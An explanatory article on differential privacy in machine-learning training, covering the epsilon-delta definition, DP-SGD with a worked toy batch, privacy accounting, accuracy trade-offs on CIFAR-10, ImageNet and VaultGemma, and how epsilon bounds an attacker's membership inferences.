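# Differential privacy in machine-learning training: why guarantees are relaxed and what a high epsilon means

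## What does differential privacy promise, and how is a model trained to meet it?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of randomised algorithms. An algorithm has it if adding or removing any single record in the input changes the probability of each possible output only within a limit. A number called epsilon sets that limit, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Computer scientists introduced DP in 2006 for answering questions about confidential databases, and machine-learning developers have since adopted it for training. In training, the input is the training set, the algorithm is the whole training procedure, and the output is the finished model.

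Theorists often recommend an epsilon of about 1, according to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a page in a public registry of DP deployments. *How to DP-fy ML*, a 2023 survey from Google Research by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, puts the usual ceiling for neural networks at 10. Because epsilon is an exponent, an epsilon of 1 lets a probability grow by a factor of about 2.7, while an epsilon of 10 lets it grow by a factor of about 22,000.

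### What a trained model can give away

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model fits its examples. Developers want those parameters to capture general patterns, such as a link between smoking and heart disease, but ordinary training doesn't prevent them from also capturing that a particular patient has heart disease. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a tutorial for practitioners, describes how an outsider could exploit this through a membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, an outsider who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis.

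Attackers can also recover the training data itself. Using only prompts, they have extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive, according to the review of earlier work in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes this test and notes that models memorise portions of their training data but far from all of it. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), models memorise more when they are larger or have seen a passage many times in training, and a longer prompt from the passage brings out more of it.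 The paper also studies attacks that combine extraction with membership inference. The attacker generates many candidate passages, then infers which ones probably came from the training set.

A high rate of reproduction can overstate how much training data a model leaks, because a capable model will copy text that is already in its prompt whether or not it trained on that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages from outside the training data, which the model cannot have memorised.

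Good test results are weak evidence that a model has learned patterns and not individuals, because test accuracy is an average and hides the outliers, who are the people most exposed. Stripping names from the data does not protect people well either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, recounts how researchers identified Netflix subscribers in a set of "anonymised" film ratings by matching them with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Publishing only totals also fails. If one query returns the number of people in a database with the sickle cell trait, and a second returns the number with the trait who are not named X, subtracting one from the other shows whether Mr X has the trait.

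### The definition

The subtraction works because both answers are exact. DP starts from the remedy, which is random noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the property, consider a trusted server that holds sensitive records and adds noise to each true answer before returning it. The definition then states how well the noise has to hide any one record. In the form that machine learning uses, an algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and every set of outputs *S*,

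$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. *S* can be any set of outputs an attacker might care about, such as all models with an unusually small error on Jane Smith's record. The probabilities come only from *M*'s random choices, so the definition requires no assumption about where the data came from. *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and ε is epsilon. δ (delta) is a small allowance, which the next few paragraphs take to be zero. The inequality must hold with *D* and *D′* in either order, so changing one record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of *e* to the power epsilon. At epsilon 0.1 that factor is about 1.1. At epsilon 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all, so privacy is perfect but the model is useless.

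Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest algorithm that meets the definition. A researcher who wants to know how many people have done something embarrassing or illegal asks each respondent to flip a coin in private. If it lands tails, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

*Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, a set of lecture slides by Ligett (2016), uses the textbook's proof to derive the epsilon by counting cases. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 3/4, because the first coin lands tails half the time and both coins land heads another quarter of the time. Someone whose true answer is no will say "yes" only when both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, so the ratio is 3. The same reasoning gives a ratio of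 3 for the answer "no", so the procedure has an epsilon of ln 3, about 1.1, and a delta of zero.

That figure means that a researcher who initially thought a respondent's true answer was equally likely to be yes or no will move only to odds of three to one after hearing "yes". The survey can still estimate how common the behavior is in the population. If a share *p* of the population has done the thing, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so if 40 percent say "yes", the estimated true share is 30 percent.

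### What delta allows

Private training uses Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and cannot satisfy the inequality with delta at zero. If two bell curves have the same width but one is slightly to the right of the other, the ratio of their heights grows without limit towards the tails, so no single epsilon covers every output. Delta covers the outputs in the far tails, which almost never occur.

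People often call delta the probability that the guarantee fails, which OpenDP considers useful intuition but not precisely correct. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a delta above zero permits a catastrophe, in which the algorithm publishes a record or even the entire dataset with probability delta. It also permits a milder outcome, in which the promised epsilon does not quite hold but a somewhat larger one does. Gaussian noise produces only the milder outcome, because for any delta above zero, however small, the guarantee holds with some finite epsilon.

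The definition alone, however, does not rule out an algorithm that exposes each record with probability delta. With a million records and a delta of 0.00001, such an algorithm would expose ten people on average. Developers are therefore usually advised to set delta far below one divided by the number of records.

### Neighbouring datasets

"Differ in one record" has three common readings. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under zero-out, a blank record replaces a real one, which keeps the dataset's size fixed and makes some proofs easier. Ponomareva and colleagues treat these two as equivalent for practical purposes. Under replace-one, any other record can replace the original, which is a more demanding test. If an algorithm adds up numbers between −1 and 1, removing one number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2.

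The same epsilon is a roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replace-one as under add-or-remove. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with an add-or-remove epsilon of 4 (and a delta of zero) has a replace-one epsilon of at most 8. Anyone comparing two published values should check which definition each uses and what it counts as a record, which may be a single example or everything one person contributed.

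### What the promise covers and what it leaves out

Dwork and Roth describe DP as a data holder's promise to each participant that allowing the use of their data will not affect them, whatever other studies or sources of information exist. The promise is approximate when epsilon is above zero, but it is unusually broad.

The guarantee holds against any attacker, with any amount of computing power, because the inequality concerns only the probabilities of outputs, not what anyone does with them. For the same reason, it holds whatever the attacker already knows. Someone with every public film rating can use the output of a DP algorithm to learn barely more about a subscriber in the dataset than about one outside it. The guarantee also covers later calculations. If a calculation uses only the output of a DP algorithm and does not go back to the data, its result has the same epsilon and delta.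 A developer can therefore compress a privately trained model, copy it or generate a million pages of text from it without weakening the guarantee for the records it trained on.

Using the data again weakens the guarantee in a way that one can calculate, using a rule called composition. In its basic form, the epsilons and deltas of successive computations on the same data each add up. Ligett points out that the rule holds even when someone designs each computation after seeing the results of the earlier ones. This happens in training, where every step starts from the parameters that the last step produced. Computations on non-overlapping parts of the data weaken the guarantee less. Together they have only the largest of the individual epsilons, because each record enters just one of them. A related rule for groups says that, when delta is zero, an algorithm with a given epsilon for one record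 has at most *k* times that epsilon for *k* records together. A family of five with one record each therefore gets a weaker guarantee as a family than any member gets alone.

DP does not protect anyone from facts that are true of a whole population. The textbook's example is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads the study and raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, and the insurer knows more about his health than before. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so under the definition it leaked nothing about him. It is hard to see how a broader idea of privacy could work, even if this one may seem narrow, because readers of any study worth doing learn something about people who were not in it.

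The promise also covers only the algorithm's output. In randomised response, respondents add the noise themselves, so they need not trust the researcher. In most private training, a company collects the raw records and adds the noise during training, so the people in the data have to trust it to guard the records and run the algorithm correctly.

### One step of private training

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits the influence of each record during training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, building on earlier work with simpler models. The most direct way to make a model private would be to train it normally and then add noise to the finished parameters. The noise would have to match the largest effect one record could have on those parameters, and nobody has a useful bound on that effect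 for a neural network. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues concluded that noise based on the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness.

At each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the computer takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers (one per parameter) that gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes how the computer picks the batch and how it processes the gradients before updating the parameters.

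In a toy example, a model has two parameters and a training set of 400 records. Each training step begins with Poisson sampling, in which each record enters the batch independently with the same probability, here 1 in 100. The expected batch size is 4, but the actual size varies from step to step, and this batch has three records.

For each of the three, the computer calculates a separate gradient. (Ordinary training needs only the average, which is much quicker to compute.) It then clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, the clipping norm. A gradient longer than *C* shrinks to length *C* and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is. With *C* = 1 the batch looks like this:

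| Record | Gradient | Length | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 1.2). The computer adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation of *C* times σ (sigma), the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, the standard deviation is 1, and a typical draw might be (0.5, −0.8), which makes the noisy sum (0.8, 0.4). The computer divides this by 4, the expected batch size, to get (0.2, 0.1). It doesn't divide by the actual size, 3, because that number depends on who is in the data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the computer completes the step by subtracting (0.02, 0.01) from the parameters.

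If record 1 had not been in the training set, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, 0.4). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and it would have been no longer if the record's original gradient had been (3000, 4000). Clipping guarantees that one record can move the sum by at most *C*, and the noise is there to blur a change of that size. Many developers of ordinary models also clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the average gradient of the batch, which puts no useful limit on any one record's contribution to that average.

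An attacker who knows the gradients of records 2 and 3 and sees the noisy sum (0.8, 0.4) can try to infer whether record 1 was included. If it was, the noise was (0.5, −0.8), with a squared length of 0.89. If it was not, the noise was (1.1, 0), with a squared length of 1.21. The probability density of this noise is proportional to *e* to the power of minus half the squared length, so the output is *e* to the power 0.16, or about 1.17, times as likely if record 1 was included. The exponent, 0.16, is the privacy loss of this output.

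Random sampling weakens the evidence further. Even if record 1 is in the training set, it had only a 1 in 100 chance of entering this batch. Someone trying to tell whether the record is in the training set must therefore average over the cases where it was and wasn't in the batch, which reduces the factor from 1.17 to about 1.002. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling. It is a large part of why long training runs can have a reasonable epsilon, and it depends on the choice of batch being random and secret.

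In this toy batch the noise is about as large as the signal, and training on it would go badly. But the noise does not grow with the batch, so it does much less harm to accuracy when each batch has thousands of examples.

### What the accountant does

A full run repeats this step thousands of times, and each repetition reveals a little more. A privacy accountant is a calculation that finds a provably valid epsilon for the whole run, much smaller than the sum of the epsilons for each step. That sum is too large to be useful, since 10,000 steps at an epsilon of 0.01 each come to 100. The accountant computes the epsilon for the run from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier, the number of steps and a chosen delta. The size of the model is not an input, and neither is the clipping norm, because the noise scales with the norm.

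A published epsilon depends on the proof used to calculate it as well as on the training algorithm. Abadi and colleagues compared two methods of calculation for 10,000 training steps with a sampling probability of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of 0.00001. The best general composition theorem of the time gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26. The training and the noise were the same, and only the proof had improved. An old epsilon may therefore overstate the leak simply because it was calculated with a less precise method.

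The moments accountant treats the privacy loss as a random quantity, as in the toy example, where a different draw of noise would have given a different loss. It bounds certain averages of the loss, called moments. These bounds add up from step to step, and the accountant converts the total into an epsilon at the end. Rényi accountants do essentially the same using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Accountants based on privacy loss distributions track the entire distribution of the loss instead of a summary, and usually give a lower epsilon.

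Privacy loss distribution accounting improves on Rényi accounting most for short runs. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million examples, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and a delta of one in a million. After one pass through the data, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of 1.2, while a privacy loss distribution accountant gives 0.59. After 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62. Epsilon also grows much more slowly than the number of steps, since a hundred times as many steps raise the lower figure only about eightfold.

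Developers can also choose epsilon first and solve for the noise. In the main theorem of Abadi and colleagues, the noise multiplier that suffices is proportional to the sampling probability and the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to epsilon. Within the range where the theorem applies, halving epsilon means doubling the noise.

### An upper limit for the worst case

The number an accountant returns is an upper limit on the leak. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) distinguish this limit from what they call the true privacy parameter of an algorithm. Finding the true value would mean searching every pair of neighbouring datasets, and every test for telling them apart, for the combination that works best. Nobody can do this for a neural network. The accountant's number is always at least as large as the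 true value, and it may be much larger.

Part of the slack comes from the data, because the proof has to allow for a record whose gradient reaches the full length *C* every time it enters a batch. Many real records have shorter gradients. If a record's gradients are only ever half that long, the noise hides it as well as a noise multiplier twice as large would hide a full-length record. The epsilon for the run stays the same, because it has to be valid for any possible record.

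The rest of the slack comes from assumptions about the attacker. Abadi and colleagues assume someone who fully knows the training procedure, can inspect the model's parameters, and may control all the training data except the one record under attack. They defend the last assumption by pointing out that developers sometimes gather data from the public, and some contributors may be hostile. The usual proof also assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, and therefore every intermediate version of the model. In federated learning, where a server sends partly trained models to people's phones, an attacker might obtain many of these versions. A company that publishes only the final model reveals less, and one that only answers queries reveals less still.

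Theorists have proved that keeping the intermediate models secret can justify a smaller epsilon, but the only such proofs that Ponomareva and colleagues found apply to convex and smooth functions, a class that does not include the error functions of deep neural networks. A developer who trains such a network with DP-SGD will therefore normally report the same epsilon whether they delete every intermediate version or publish them all.

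## Why do developers train at epsilon 8 and not at epsilon 1?

A smaller epsilon requires more noise, and more noise usually makes a model less accurate. Extra data and computing power can offset the noise, but many developers lack enough of one or both, so they accept a larger epsilon. The accuracy lost at a small epsilon varies widely between projects. On a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, the best results of 2021 and 2022 were about 20 percentage points less accurate at an epsilon of 1 than at 8. Yet in 2025 Google trained a language model on 13 trillion tokens at an epsilon of 2.

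### How large the noise is

After DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size *B*, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σ*C*/*B*, where σ is the noise multiplier and *C* is the clipping norm. For a model with *d* parameters, and so *d* entries, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of the whole noise vector as about

$$\frac{\sigma\, C\, \sqrt{d}}{B}.$$

The signal, which is the average of the clipped gradients, has a length of at most *C*.

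Google's VaultGemma has about 1 billion parameters. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), gives a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 text sequences. Multiplying 0.614 by the square root of the parameter count, about 31,600, and dividing by the batch size gives a noise vector about 0.04*C* long, where *C* is the clipping norm. With the same multiplier and a batch of 512, the noise would be about 38*C* long. The signal, which is the average of the clipped gradients, is at most *C* long, so the noise would be at least about 38 times as long.

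These ratios only roughly indicate how much the noise harms training. The signal is usually much shorter than *C*, because the gradients of different examples partly cancel. But the noise is spread over a billion directions, so very little of it lies along the signal. Even with the batch of 512, the noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.0012*C*. The noise also changes direction at random from step to step, so much of it cancels over a long run.

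Many researchers saw the square root of *d* as a reason to keep private models small. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 16-layer and 40-layer networks of the same design. The 40-layer network was more accurate at every epsilon they tried from 2 to 8, but the 16-layer network was slightly more accurate at 1.

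Epsilon affects the noise through the multiplier, as the theorem of Abadi and colleagues describes. With *N* records the sampling probability is *B*/*N*, and dividing the theorem's multiplier by *B* gives the noise in each entry of the averaged gradient:

$$\frac{\sigma}{B} \;\propto\; \frac{\sqrt{T}}{N\varepsilon},$$

where *T* is the number of steps. The batch size has cancelled out. Lowering epsilon from 8 to 1 multiplies the noise by eight, and to bring it back down a developer would need eight times as many records or one sixty-fourth as many steps. Most developers can't get the records, and so few steps would leave the model barely trained.

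The formula holds only when each batch is a fairly large share of the dataset. Small datasets usually meet this condition, and models trained on them lose the most accuracy at a low epsilon.

### What clipping and computing add

Clipping also introduces an error. In the toy batch of three records, the gradients sum to (2.1, 5.2) before clipping and to (0.3, 1.2) after it, which points in a slightly different direction. Unlike the noise, which averages out over many steps, this error is a bias and can push the model the same way at each step.

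Raising *C* reduces the bias but increases the noise. De and colleagues note that a wide range of small values of *C* works about equally well, provided the developer adjusts the learning rate to match. They take this as a sign that noise does more harm than bias.

Private training also needs more computation, partly because it computes a separate gradient for each example and partly because the batches have to be very large. VaultGemma's developers used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time. The chips repeated this 64 times before each update to the model, and training took 100,000 updates. The team cut the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches feasible.

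### Accuracy at different epsilons

De and colleagues also collected the best earlier results on CIFAR-10. In 2021 Tramèr and Boneh had trained small models on hand-designed image features. The table compares the test accuracy of those models with that of the better of De and colleagues' two networks. All of these models were trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

| Epsilon | Hand-designed features, 2021 | Deep networks, 2022 |
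|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 4 | not given | 73.5% |
| 8 | not given | 81.4% |
| No privacy | about 71% | over 95% |

Modi and colleagues report that the best non-private models now exceed 99 percent accuracy. The simpler models did better under heavy noise because they learn in few updates, but they had little room to improve as the noise fell.

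Better technique can matter as much as epsilon. De and colleagues raised a network's accuracy on held-out images from 50.8 to 79.7 percent while keeping epsilon at 8. This 29-point gain is larger than the difference between epsilons of 1 and 8 in the table. They first improved the network by replacing batch normalisation, a common component that mixes information between examples and so breaks the privacy proof. The largest later gain, about 7 points, came from computing gradients for 16 altered copies of each image and averaging those gradients before clipping. The copies don't raise epsilon, because the clipped average still has a length of at most *C*, but they require about 16 times as many gradient calculations.

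*Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than De and colleagues did, using a network first trained on computer-generated random images, which contain nobody's data. A method that takes less computation can still score much lower. In *DP-MicroAdam*, Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) trained the same 16-layer design with ordinary DP-SGD and reached 52.4 percent at an epsilon of 2 and 71.0 percent at 8, where De and colleagues had reached 64.9 and 79.5 percent.

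*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 83 percent at an epsilon of 1. This figure is not comparable with the others because the guarantee covers the images and leaves the labels public. The method also adds randomness to the model's output probabilities rather than to its gradients. The gradients still depend on the original images, so a guarantee for the outputs does not automatically extend to the trained parameters.

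ImageNet is a harder test, with about 1.3 million training photographs. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 32.4 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 8 with private training and no extra data. The previous best was 6.9 percent at an epsilon of 13.2. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites 39.2 percent at an epsilon of 8 as the best result, against about 90 percent without privacy. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1 percent by training on eight H100 chips for eight and a half days. That is 68 chip-days, about half of the 128 they list for the 32.4 percent result.

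Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to results on medical images. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC, a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For one type of small network trained without public data, raising epsilon from 1 to 8 increased the score only from 78.2 to 79.7 on chest X-rays, and from 63.7 to 67.4 on a collection of retinal scans about one-sixth the size. A larger network that had first trained on public images gained much more on the retinal scans, rising from 69.3 to 80.8, close to the 83.6 it reached without privacy.

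A standard measure of a language model's quality can miss some of the harm from private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and used another model to check each claim against the real article. For articles about AI, 37.7 percent of claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 percent at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6 percent at an epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9 percent before this training, so at an epsilon of 8 it seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics.

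The drop was smaller for science articles, from 56.1 percent without privacy to 53.5 percent at an epsilon of 8. The private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, even though they made more false statements. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Accuracy tends to drop most for people who are rare in the data. If a group supplies 1 percent of a batch, its members can together contribute at most 0.01*C* to the averaged gradient, but the noise is as large for them as for everyone else. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, which help a small group influence the model in ordinary training, but clipping shortens those gradients the most.

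Modi and colleagues describe the tension between privacy and fairness as well known. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar effect with rare facts. A privately trained model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the training data, and under stricter epsilons the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested.

DP is partly meant to limit what a model learns from small groups, since a model that learns nothing from any single record will also learn little from a handful of similar ones. This is a serious drawback if those records belong to patients with an uncommon condition. Average accuracy can hide the loss, so a developer has to measure accuracy for each group separately.

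### How 8 became the customary value

Abadi and colleagues reported their headline results in 2016 at an epsilon of 8. Their models reached 97 percent accuracy on a set of handwritten digits and, with help from public images, 73 percent on CIFAR-10. Later researchers used similar values so that they could compare their methods with earlier ones. The two most accurate earlier CIFAR-10 results that De and colleagues list have epsilons of 7.42 and 7.5. De and colleagues tested epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and put the result for 8 in their abstract.

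Mokhtari and colleagues have since proposed 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard test values. They point out that nobody can say whether 90 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 1 is better or worse than 95 percent at 2, so researchers need fixed values to compare methods. They chose these four because they span the range researchers usually consider, which is a sensible reason for a benchmark but doesn't show that 8 protects anyone well enough. An epsilon of 8 was also convenient because it was high enough for a neural network to learn something useful and still below the usual ceiling of 10.

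### Buying a smaller epsilon

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that developers should usually ask how much data and computation they need for reasonable privacy and accuracy, rather than whether DP will work for their model. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) gives an early example of using more computation to lower epsilon. On ImageNet, batches 64 times as large and 64 times as many passes through the data cut epsilon almost 15,000-fold, from 980 million to 67,000, while accuracy stayed between 56 and 58 percent. Even the lower epsilon is too high to offer any meaningful guarantee.

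*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies more systematically how epsilon, data and computation trade off against one another. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. For ordinary language models those resources are mainly data and computation, and private training adds epsilon.

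The researchers trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT is an older language model that learns to fill in missing words. They varied the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, and recorded each model's error as training went on. They assumed that epsilon and batch size affect the error mainly through this ratio. A privacy accountant can calculate the ratio for any combination of epsilon, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, so the researchers could predict the error for combinations they had not trained with.

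McKenna and colleagues' main finding is that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones and train on far more text. With 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the best size for a private model is around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion for an ordinary one. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but they found that for private training with epsilons between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. The baselines they compared used 5 to 100 times as much computation as the best configuration, at similar privacy and quality.

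They also found that adding computation eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the error stopped falling noticeably at about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, when the best model had 114 million parameters. This fits the formula for the noise, in which larger batches reduce the noise until each batch is a sizeable share of the data. After that, only more data, fewer steps or a larger epsilon will reduce it further. The turning point is a batch size of roughly *N* times the square root of epsilon divided by *T*.

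If batches are small compared with that turning point, however, neither a larger epsilon nor more data reduces the noise much. Sinha and McKenna (2025) likewise write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that raising epsilon brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computation or data. An epsilon of 8 is therefore most useful to a developer with a small dataset and may bring little benefit to one with abundant data.

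### VaultGemma as a test

VaultGemma shows that a language model with a billion parameters can be trained without a large epsilon. McKenna and colleagues had estimated that training a model of this size optimally might take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Google trained VaultGemma with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about one in 9 billion, but the guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person.

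The amount of text made this possible. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the collection. This is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well inside the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. By their standard approximation, the run took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

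VaultGemma's batches were very large, but only about a hundredth of the size at which larger batches would stop reducing the noise. In this range, the noise depends only weakly on epsilon. A rough calculation from the published settings suggests that an epsilon of 1 would have required only about a tenth more noise, and an epsilon of 8 about a third less. De and colleagues used batches of up to 16,384 from only 50,000 images on CIFAR-10, so each reduction in epsilon required a much larger increase in noise.

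The model was still much weaker than an ordinary one. The VaultGemma Team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
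| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is a fair overall summary, but the results vary by benchmark. VaultGemma answers nearly twice as many trivia questions as GPT-2 but trails it by 9 points on HellaSwag and 13 on ARC-C, where guessing among four options would score about 25. Its largest gap with Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, which depends on remembering individual facts. Ramesh and colleagues also found VaultGemma less factually accurate than the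 non-private Gemma models.

Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and training recipe, so some of the gap could come from improvements Google made between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

A larger epsilon would probably not have closed much of the gap either, because it would have removed little noise. McKenna and colleagues found that even at an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection, there was enough noise that the best balance between tokens and parameters looked more like the one for an epsilon of 1 than the one for ordinary training. For a developer with a web-sized dataset, most of the gap comes from using DP at all, and choosing an epsilon of 2 instead of 8 widens it only slightly.

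Few developers of models for sensitive data are in that position. The retinal collection that Mokhtari and colleagues used has 35,126 training images. A hospital with a collection of that size can rent more chips, but it can't readily find eight times as many patients. If it used the larger, publicly pretrained network, its AUC would be more than 11 points lower at an epsilon of 1 than at an epsilon of 8.

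## What does epsilon 8 guarantee on paper?

By the definition alone, an epsilon of 8 guarantees very little. One record can multiply the probability of an output by up to *e* to the power 8, or about 2,981. But this greatly understates the protection for a model trained with DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise that satisfies an epsilon of 8 also satisfies many stricter limits that the published figure omits.

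### What an attacker may come to believe

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a training set except one. They also know what the remaining record contains, but not whether the developer included it. They start with some belief that it was included, then see the model. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\text{new odds} \;=\; \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{this model, if the record was included}]}{\Pr[\text{this model, if it was not}]} .$$

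If delta is zero, seeing the trained model can multiply someone's odds that a particular record was in the training data by at most *e* to the power epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, that limit is about 2,981. A belief of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, can then rise to odds of 2,981 to 1, or 99.97 percent. A belief of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, can rise to about 30 to 1, or 97 percent. At an epsilon of 1, the same two beliefs can rise only to 73 percent and 2.7 percent.

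The limit loosens quickly between those values. The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, calculates that at an epsilon of 5 a suspicion of 10 percent can already become 94 percent. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, derive the largest possible rise from any starting belief:

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}-1}{e^{\varepsilon/2}+1}.$$

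An attacker's belief that a record was in the training data can rise by up to 24 percentage points at an epsilon of 1 and 96 points at an epsilon of 8. The 96-point rise takes the attacker from being almost certain that the record was absent (a 1.8 percent chance it was present) to being almost certain that it was present (98.2 percent).

Delta barely changes these figures. Kazan and colleagues prove that slightly looser limits on belief hold with a probability slightly lower than one minus delta. For an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, their formula gives an effective epsilon of about 8.001 with a probability of at least 99 percent. They also point out that it is wrong to assume the original limits hold with probability one minus delta.

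Assuming that the attacker knows all the other records isolates the effect of one record, though the assumption may seem extreme. A less informed attacker might also learn facts about the whole population, and DP does not hide those. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) handles such attackers by comparing what they would conclude from the real output with what they would conclude if someone had replaced one person's record before the output was computed. It counts only the difference between the two conclusions as a loss of privacy.

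### The errors an attacker must make

The guarantee can also be read as a limit on how accurate an attacker can be. In a membership inference attack, the false positive rate is the probability that the attacker guesses "member" when the record was absent. The false negative rate is the probability that the attacker guesses "not a member" when the record was present. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate.

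The definition limits these rates directly. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker guesses "member". The probability that training produces a model in *S* is the detection rate if the record is present, and the false positive rate if it is absent. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta .$$

At an epsilon of 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 1 percent can detect at most about 2.7 percent of members. At an epsilon of 8, the bound rises to about 3,000 percent, which doesn't limit the attack because a detection rate can't exceed 100 percent.

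The definition also applies to the models for which the attacker guesses "not a member". With the two datasets swapped, it gives

$$\text{false negative rate} \;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \text{false positive rate}).$$

An epsilon of 8 allows an attacker to detect up to 99.97 percent of members, missing about one in 3,000, while wrongly identifying 1 percent of non-members as members.

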